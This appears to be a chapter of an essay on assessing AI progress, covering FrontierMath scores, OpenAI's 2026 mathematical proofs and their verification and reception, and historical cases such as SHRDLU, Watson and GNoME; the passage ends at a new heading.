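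### FrontierMath and the limits of a steep curve

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 are a recent example of very fast improvement. Epoch AI released the benchmark in July 2025 with 50 problems. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each condensing a few weeks of research in their own field into one question with an answer that a computer can check. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the best score at launch was about 5%, and that Epoch had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

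| Best score or model | Problem set | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score in July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The change of problem set explains part of the rise. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If none of those 19 problems could be scored fairly before, the highest possible score on the original set was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would equal roughly 61% on sound problems. Some of the errors may have been harmless, so the true adjustment is probably smaller. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch found that all models scored higher on the corrected set, with similar rankings.

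In November 2025, when models kept running out of space to work through problems, Epoch AI also let them read and write ten times as much text on each one, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

More worryingly, OpenAI may have had an unfair advantage, because it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of the problems. Results from two of its models don't suggest that access helped, though. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro were 18% and 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*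 (2026).

So the models did get much better at these problems. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September, after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has ever got it right, and Astra's own score works out at 40 of the 41 private problems. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

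However, Astra did very badly on a test of open problems, solving two of 68, or 3%. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem.

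Every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author found in a few weeks, and the model only has to submit that answer. Nobody knew the answers to the Erdős problems, and a model has to give a complete proof. The 3% is also low partly because the Erdős set contains only problems that were still open in August 2026, which leaves out any that AI had already solved.

A fast rise in a test score doesn't show how much the models improved in general. Suppose a test has 40 problems that would each take an expert between two and four weeks. A model that can do one week of an expert's work scores close to zero, and one that can do five weeks' work scores close to 100%. That fivefold improvement is large, but a problem that would take an expert a year is still far beyond the better model.

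Mathematics may also be unusually easy for AI to improve at. Its answers are right or wrong, as Mint points out, and AI companies train heavily on work that a computer can grade. While Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to nearly 90%, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the technology journalist Kevin Roose, who thinks almost nobody is taking seriously the possibility that models will get through every discipline the way they are getting through mathematics. That could happen, since the 3% on the Erdős problems is close to where Tier 4 began, and the freelance scores have since risen to 41.3%. But the evidence would have to come from the other disciplines, because the Tier 4 scores would look the same whether or not progress spread to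 them.

### How a small probability can reverse a ranking

Because the future is uncertain, the natural way to value a result is to add its present value to the value of its possible successors, multiplied by their probability:

$$V = v_0 + p\,S$$

Here $v_0$ is what the result is worth today, $p$ is the probability that it leads to valuable successors, and $S$ is what they would be worth.

Suppose result A saves companies $20 million but leads to no further advances. Result B is worth $1 million today but might lead to later advances worth $1 billion.

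| Probability that B has successors | Value of A | Expected value of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $20 million | $11 million |
| 3% | $20 million | $31 million |

The ranking reverses at a probability of 1.9%. Two experts who agree on everything that A and B can do could still rank them in opposite orders, because one puts the probability at 1% and the other at 3%. Nobody can estimate the chances of a new method that precisely. The formula is also easy to abuse by imagining valuable enough successors. If the successor would be worth a trillion dollars, a probability of 0.01% is enough to make B worth over $100 million.

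Delay reduces the value of B. If the successors would arrive in ten years and we discount the future by 5% a year, their $1 billion is worth about $614 million today, and B needs a probability of 3.1% to beat A.

The biggest adjustment is for what would have happened anyway. Suppose that without B, somebody else would have produced the same successors two years later. B then gets credit only for the successors arriving two years earlier, which is worth about $57 million at the same discount rate, and its break-even probability rises to 33%. People who credit a result with everything that followed it usually skip this adjustment.

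### Signs that appear early

Some evidence about a result's future arrives long before its successors do.

| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent reuse | A group with no ties to the builders gets the method to work | People may follow fashion or funding |
| Falling cost | The same score takes less money, computing or human help | A method can get cheap without getting any broader |
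| Transfer to new tasks | The method works on a task that its builders didn't choose | The new task may be too similar to the old one |
| Follow-up work | Others use the finding to answer questions they couldn't answer before | Papers can pile up around a dead end |

Transfer to other problems is usually the most informative sign of future usefulness, and people can often test it within months. It distinguishes AlexNet from Deep Blue fairly well, since AlexNet's methods transferred more widely. Strong chess programs later ran on PCs, so anyone judging by falling cost alone would have expected Deep Blue to lead to something much broader.

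Independent reuse is good evidence that a method works, but weaker evidence that it is the best one available. Koch and Peterson describe deep learning as a "monoculture" that grew at the expense of other lines of research. Once most of the money, data and hardware support one approach, researchers have good reasons to use it even if a neglected alternative would have done better.

Follow-up work takes the longest to judge. Koch and Peterson explain that a scientific field decides what a claim is worth as researchers try to use it in their own work, which takes an unpredictable amount of time. Early excitement can fade when researchers find that the claim is weaker or less useful than they thought, so a count of new papers after six months mostly measures that excitement.

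We can learn only in hindsight how far an approach keeps improving, what its successors are worth, and whether somebody else would have got there anyway. The last can stay uncertain even after a complete success. A Swiss group won image-recognition contests with neural networks on graphics cards in 2011, a year before AlexNet, so much of what followed AlexNet might have happened without it.

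## A case where the criteria disagree: OpenAI's mathematical proofs of 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI published AI-written proofs for hundreds of open mathematical problems. Some of the problems are among the hardest in the subject, hardly any of the answers have a practical use, and few people understand the most important proofs. Mathematicians largely agree on these points but not on how much progress the proofs represent. Some call 6 October, when most of the proofs came out, one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. Others say they have learned almost nothing from the most famous proof.

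### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft and the weather. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\nabla^2 u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity, and $f$ is any outside force, such as stirring. The term $(u \cdot \nabla)u$ causes most of the difficulty. It describes how the moving fluid carries its own motion along, which can make small swirls stronger.

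A much simpler equation shows what might go wrong. If a quantity $x$ starts at 1 and grows at the rate $x^2$, then $x = 1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at time $t = 1$. In a fluid, viscosity works against this kind of growth. For about 90 years, nobody could show whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can still reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't reach infinite speed, so such a "blowup" would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

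In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that a proof that a blowup can happen may use an outside force. It is easy to invent a flow that blows up and then calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the other terms in the equations grow without limit and still cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

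OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that does this, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. The company began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Nearly 100 agents running on an unreleased model first settled an easier question, about a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean so that a computer could check it.

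OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted results on a closely related problem. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had obtained those results with a lot of help from AI. A dispute over credit began the same day.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a statement about what they called "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, they mainly argue that the companies' drive to solve famous problems harms mathematics, because an idea from an AI never fully comes to life until trained mathematicians develop it and connect it to the rest of the subject. OpenAI responded ten days later by creating an advisory group of mathematicians, including Martin Hairer, who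 had signed the statement. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the group helps to review and publish results but has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues them.

### The October release and the zero-free strip

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, from algebra to quantum computing. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis from the research group Paradigm 3, the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

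The most celebrated of these results is about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any number $x$, and they want to know how far the true count can stray from it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this question to the zeta function, which begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

You can picture the input $s$, a complex number, as a point on a map, with its "real part" as the east–west position. The sum works only when the real part is above 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to the rest of the map. The "zeros" are the points where the function equals zero. The important ones all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the further they are from the strip's centre line, the further the count of primes can stray. The Riemann hypothesis is that these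 zeros all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of this strip, and the slivers get thinner higher up the map. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, the strip has none below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The error in the estimate is then at most about $x^{7/8}$, compared with about $x^{1/2}$ if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

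For example, there are roughly $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. If we ignore the smaller factors in both formulas, the new result limits the error to about $10^{21}$, or 5% of the total. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about $10^{12}$, a billion times less.

### What people had checked by December

The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof runs without errors, and the mathematicians NPR interviewed generally believe it is correct. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still expects the code to contain a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof mathematicians have spent months trying to read is not the one a computer has checked. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided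 on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC in December, says that people have not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution with as much confidence as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

About 42% of the main results in the October release came with Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the other manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October it had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean checks a proof only against the statement entered, so a valid proof of a slightly different statement would also pass.

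That is unlikely to have happened with the zero-free strip. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, and an independent check of the proof gave the same result. A stronger reason to believe it came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct the next day. The hypothesis places every important zero on the centre line, which implies that none is beyond 7/8.

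The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize money. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, says of the Riemann prize that the rules date from before AI and that "we haven't decided".

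On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. This claim is impossible to judge so far because OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### How hard the problems were

Judged by difficulty, these are probably the most impressive results AI has produced. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that proving the zero-free strip would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (quoted in Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). He would have considered even a slightly wider zero-free region a massive breakthrough.

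Experts had also gone on record in advance. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that the mathematician Alain Connes called the Clay Institute's prize problems "totally inaccessible to computers" when the prizes were announced in 2000. Since he thought computers could not solve them, he can't be accused of choosing an easy test to make AI look good.

A problem's age is a less reliable guide. Navier–Stokes had been open for about 90 years, but Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. People had already done much of the work, so by 2026 it was easier than you would guess from its age.

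The difficulty of the October problems as a group is harder to judge, because no one is an expert on all 372. Leech and colleagues report that the problems include 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled that ranking. The reactions of specialists are better evidence. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu says he looked at the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems in his field. He adds that some people still said the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through cases.

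Kontorovich's comparison is about what the result would have meant if a person had produced it. As Benson-Tilsen warned, that doesn't show what else a model can do. Eugenia Cheng compared Alpöge's proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". Cheng's comparison works better as a point about mathematics than about AI, because landing a helicopter on Everest would be excellent evidence of how good helicopters have become.

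### What anyone can do with the results

Engineers will keep using the Navier–Stokes equations as before. The blowup happens in an idealised fluid under a carefully designed force, and it won't happen around a real aircraft. Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of the equations could eventually lead to better models of turbulence and lift, but the proof doesn't provide that yet. The zero-free strip also has no practical use, according to Leech and colleagues. It removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, but the random versions are already fast.

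The October result most likely to look useful is about multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that AI models and much other software work with. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps for tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 over several decades, and OpenAI's model reduced it to 2.25. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called it a particularly amazing result.

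However, the exponent only describes the method's speed on large enough tables. Suppose the new method takes $C \times n^{2.25}$ steps. It beats the school method only when $n$ is greater than $C^{4/3}$. If $C$ were a billion, the tables would need a trillion rows before the new method saved time. The real value of $C$ may be quite different, but according to a comment on the blog thezvi (2026), nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice.

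A few mathematicians already benefit from AI proofs. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed several technical complications from his research, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). He thinks it is good that the problem is solved but doesn't know whether anyone understands the solution yet. Nobody had verified that proof either, so Kim's simpler argument is, for now, only as reliable as a manuscript he can't check by reading.

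### How much of the work was the model's

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems in October and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It claims to have fully solved about 6% of the 4,000. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the open Erdős problems discussed in the previous section, though the two lists may differ a lot in difficulty. No human mathematician has ever solved 6% of the well-known problems in every branch of the subject, so the low percentage hardly counts against the model.

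The model's failure rate affects how far readers should trust the proofs that lack a Lean version. Suppose the model wrote wrong proofs for 3,660 of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI's checks caught 99% of them. The remaining 37 or so would make up about a tenth of the published results. The actual number may be much lower, but outsiders need to see the failures to estimate it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. He expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

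The cost of the results varied widely. NPR estimates that the Navier–Stokes proof cost $6 million to $10 million. The average October result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the total is about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem solved. That is far too little to run thousands of agents, so the model didn't rely on a Navier–Stokes-style search for most of these results. The zero-free strip was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure and probably cost much more.

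OpenAI's staff also managed the agents' work on Navier–Stokes. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and concentrated on it after the related problem was solved. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the best ideas, which they passed from one group to another. By OpenAI's account, the agents supplied the mathematics. Rumours that somebody had solved the problem also helped, because they were a good reason to think it could be solved. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI's Noam Brown, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

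Outsiders know much less about human help with the October proofs. OpenAI disclosed the prompts for only ten of them, along with short summaries of the model's attempts, and hasn't explained how it chose the problems. Some of the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these, and suggested that the model may have posed them itself. If it did, that would be evidence of another skill, but the 9% would be hard to interpret, since the model could have picked questions that suited it.

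#### Originality and the dispute over unpublished work

The proofs draw heavily on earlier mathematics, as human proofs do. The manuscript on the zero-free strip describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. Roman Sauer found that a favourite trick of his, which he had used in a paper with a colleague, appears in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Seeing that a known trick works somewhere unexpected is much of what mathematicians mean by originality, so I would count this as good evidence of skill, provided nobody suggested the connection to the model.

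The Navier–Stokes proof raises a more serious question, whether OpenAI's model drew on other people's drafts. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, building on a programme that Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. He said he got no answer. At first he said he was making no accusation, but he later told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI, or its agents, had known more about the pair's work than it admitted.

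OpenAI denies this. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair released it. It also points out that the proofs are very different, and that its result on fluids without viscosity involves no outside force, while theirs does. In September the company added that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

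The two proofs differ, which is decent evidence against simple copying, but a hint about which approach was promising could have helped without leaving much trace in the final proof. An outside investigator with access to OpenAI's training data and the agents' 2.7 million messages could probably settle whether this happened. Without such an investigation, the charge is unproven, and the evidence that the result was independent is mainly OpenAI's word. Even if Buckmaster were right, only the system's share of the credit would change.

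### What the proofs may lead to

Other researchers started using the October results within days. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up paper on the zero-free strip. Four other manuscripts in OpenAI's release cite the strip result, but they are weak evidence that it is useful to others, since the same model wrote them.

Building on unchecked work is also risky, because a mistake in one manuscript could invalidate several others. The release includes the model's proposed proof that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions, a question known as Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote about it.

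Knowing that the zero-free strip exists became much less valuable on 20 November, when Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a stronger result. OpenAI's result had been the best of its kind for 45 days. Alpöge traces his approach to a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, and his code doesn't import OpenAI's proof. Other people may also have been close. Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026) reports that two researchers released a 940-page proof at about the same time, after 12 years of traditional work. If mathematicians were about to prove the full hypothesis anyway, the strip's lasting value is mostly in its method, such as the new sieve, and in what it showed about AI.

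Aaronson cares most about what the release showed about AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, which thezvi quotes at length, he calls 6 October "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which computing problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He predicts that some people will still call the solutions AI slop, or say that the 372 problems were just glorified contest puzzles. He thinks anyone whom evidence could persuade would have changed their mind years ago.

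Aaronson is right about the people who deny that the results are real, since it is very hard to maintain that the Riemann strip is a contest puzzle. But someone can accept all 372 solutions and still doubt that the same thing will happen outside mathematics. The economist Kevin Bryan said that if he ran strategy at an AI company, his top priority would be to do this for medicine and batteries as fast as possible. A company that tried would have no equivalent of Lean to check overnight which of 4,000 proposed drugs work.

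The release may also do some damage. Henry Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, which gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Solving hundreds at once uses up part of that resource. Henry Bradford worries that talented young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. If they don't learn it, fewer people will be able to develop the results, which is close to what the Fields medallists feared. An estimate of future usefulness should subtract this loss, though nobody knows how large it will be.

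### One proof under several headings

Leech and colleagues don't give the October results a single grade. They assess the most important ones under separate headings, which makes their analysis a rare published example of judging AI results by several criteria at once. Their assessment of the zero-free strip looks like this:

| Heading | Assessment | Nearest criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significance | Unprecedented if true, and other results no longer depend on an unproved assumption | Difficulty and future usefulness |
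| Formalised | Yes, and someone else repeated the check | None, since this is about whether the result is real |
| Originality | Perhaps "nothing much", though it includes a new sieve | Skill |
| Follow-ups | Yes | Future usefulness |
| Practicality | None | Usefulness |

With separate headings, nobody has to decide how many points of significance make up for having no practical use. A reader who cares about applications can go straight to the last row. The headings also keep the doubt about originality from lowering the grade for significance, which often happens when people argue about whether a result is impressive overall.

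I disagree with one row, "originality." The number theorist Frank Calegari called the strip a strong intermediate result that nobody imagined anyone would prove without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof that combines known methods to do something experts hadn't thought possible seems original to me.

None of the headings asks whether anybody understands the proof.

### Whether understanding is a fifth criterion

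James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford who signed the September statement, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". It doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the main idea connects to other work. Both believed the proof was correct.

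Reactions to the October manuscripts were similar but more varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that some were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

This may be a problem with the writing, which people can fix. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Human mathematicians publish unreadable papers too. Buckmaster called OpenAI's paper terribly written, then admitted that his own rushed paper, which AI had also heavily influenced, wasn't very well written either. So a complaint made two weeks after a proof appears is weak evidence of what people will have learned from it in five years. But someone still has to do the rewriting, and 722 manuscripts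 published in one day need far more of it than mathematicians can do quickly.

Others think an answer is valuable even when nobody can explain it. The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy says that AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. Kim's research became simpler before he understood why the theorem he was using is true. Ana Caraiani, his supervisor at Imperial College London, disagrees. She says it is crucial in mathematics to know why something is true as well as what is true. But she also calls the Riemann proof largely a "victory of human mathematics", because it relies on structures that people built.

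One could also argue that understanding is already covered by the other criteria. People who understand a proof can adapt it to new problems, which is a form of future usefulness. This is true, but I don't think it is the whole of what Maynard means. Imagine a machine that correctly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question and never gives a reason. It would do well on all four criteria. Its questions could be as hard as anyone liked, engineers could use its answers today, nobody could put them down to luck, and they would lead to countless further results. Maynard could still say that it had missed the point, since for him the Navier–Stokes problem "wasn't about only answering this problem, it was about the human understanding behind it". (Mathematicians would no doubt use such a machine to work out the reasons for themselves, one small question at a time. But then the understanding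 would come from them.)

Understanding should be a separate criterion when the result is in mathematics or science. It matters less for judging the AI system, because a system can be very skilled and still be bad at explaining itself. I think this distinction resolves much of the disagreement about OpenAI's proofs. They are strong evidence of progress in AI, and they add many facts to mathematics. How much they add to what mathematicians understand depends on work that people have barely started.

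Understanding can be tested, though it is harder to measure than a score. A specialist who has understood a proof should be able to explain its main idea to a colleague in an hour, say which steps could be shortened, and predict what happens when a condition changes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a natural case for such a test, because its blowup needs an outside force and mathematicians would like to know whether a blowup can happen without one. Anyone who understands OpenAI's vortex should be able to say whether it would survive without the force, and if not, what goes wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed in a 79-page paper on 20 November that a blowup can happen without an outside force, but they haven't yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

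## Results that were overrated and results that were discounted

Most judgments of OpenAI's proofs are only weeks old, and some will turn out to be wrong. Older cases show how people come to overrate or discount the progress a result represents, and whether anyone could have caught the mistake at the time.

### SHRDLU and the ELIZA effect

In 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, finished SHRDLU, a program that discussed on-screen toy blocks in typed English. When a user told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one in its grip and put it in the box, the program worked out which block "it" meant. SHRDLU could also explain why it had moved something. After a user defined a "steeple" as two green cubes and a pyramid, it built one. Winograd's thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, credited the program with "a simple model of its own mentality".

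In his Meaningness essay, David Chapman calls SHRDLU's published dialogue perhaps the most spectacular AI demonstration of all time, and says it kept researchers confident in their approach for the next fifteen years. Vendelø (2002), in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, still introduced SHRDLU as a program that "really understands this world".

Winograd himself was more modest about the dialogue. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he recalled working through it very carefully, line by line. SHRDLU would probably have answered other questions if they were close enough to the ones in the dialogue, but nobody tried to make it good enough for a stranger to use, because the pressure was to build something they could demo.

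By then Winograd had rejected the whole programme of research. He told Vendelø that he disagreed with its basic assumption, that human intelligence is similar in nature to programs that manipulate symbols. In the essay *Thinking machines*, he saw "a larger grain of truth in the criticisms than in the enthusiastic predictions" and compared the intelligence AI could produce to a bureaucracy's. *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer* (1995), a special issue of Informatica that included the essay, examined whether Dreyfus and Winograd had been right, and its editors thought they had. Winograd nevertheless believed that thinking is a purely mechanical process, and he never concluded that machines can't think. He believed that the field still lacked the basic science.

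It is easy to judge SHRDLU's admirers too harshly in hindsight. The forum discussion *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* warns that past predictions also felt convincing, for reasons that were sensible at the time. One participant argues that SHRDLU did understand its blocks, because it had an accurate model of them, and that the problem was extending the model to anything more complicated. That seems right to me. The skill was real, but it covered a world that about 50 words could describe, and admirers mistook it for skill at English. They would have learned a lot by spending an hour typing in their own questions.

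In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning what people typed into questions. Some users came to believe that it understood them. Weizenbaum was alarmed that such a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants is now called the *ELIZA effect*, and it can persist even when people know how the program works.

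The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many of ELIZA's users avoided questions that would confuse it, to keep the illusion going. Winograd's dialogue had a similar limitation, since he prepared the questions as well as the program. So a fluent conversation is weak evidence of skill unless someone in it is trying to make the program fail.

### Watson's move from Jeopardy! to medicine

IBM's Watson passed a much harder public test. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, winning $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. The clues were full of puns and indirect hints, and contestants had a few seconds to respond. Watson searched a large store of text, generated possible answers, scored the evidence for each and buzzed in when the best answer scored high enough.

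IBM began promoting Watson for health care within days of its *Jeopardy!* win. The idea was reasonable, since doctors can't read everything published in their field and Watson could search text very quickly. But *Jeopardy!* is easier for a machine than it looks. IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers to a sample of past clues were titles of Wikipedia articles. The best treatment for a cancer patient instead depends on a messy medical record, other illnesses and what the patient wants, and nobody may ever find out whether another treatment would have worked better.

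The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on an IBM Watson project and then shelved it. University auditors criticised how the centre had managed the project, but said they were not judging the technology. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained another product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that much of the training had used a small number of invented patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022.

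IBM's engineers deserved the praise they got for Watson's victory. The mistake was to judge how useful Watson would be in a hospital by how hard the quiz was for people. Anyone could have asked in 2011 whether medical questions have short answers that somebody has already written down, but they couldn't have known how far IBM would get with the ones that don't, given several years and a lot of money.

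### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 stable enough to be promising candidates to make in a laboratory. The company compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, appeared in *Nature*.

A proposed crystal counts as "stable" here if no combination of known compounds that uses the same atoms has a lower calculated energy. A crystal that fails this test would tend to break down into the lower-energy combination, so the researchers reject it. GNoME's neural network predicted which candidates were likely to pass, and a slower physics calculation then checked them.

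A crystal can pass this test even if nobody knows how to make it or would want it. The result also depends on which competing materials the researchers know about, so a later discovery can show that a "stable" crystal is unstable. DeepMind reported that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence for the calculations but covers a very small share of the total.

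Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked at a selection of the 380,000. They wrote in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 that they saw "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once. More than 18,000 of the candidates, or about 5%, contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium and actinium, which rules out almost any practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the candidates "materials", a word they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use. They had found no strikingly novel compounds on the list, though they expected there were some.

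Their critique applies more to the announcement than to the method, which they thought was promising. Researchers have kept working on related methods. *Crystal-structure design by agentic AI in a language of motifs* (2026) cites GNoME, the critique and several newer systems that generate crystals directly, though a citation doesn't show that anyone has found a use for GNoME's list.

The number 380,000 misled people because they read it as a count of useful discoveries, when it counted candidates that might prove useful later. People could also have caught this error at the time by having experts look at the entries, as Cheetham and Seshadri did.

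### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

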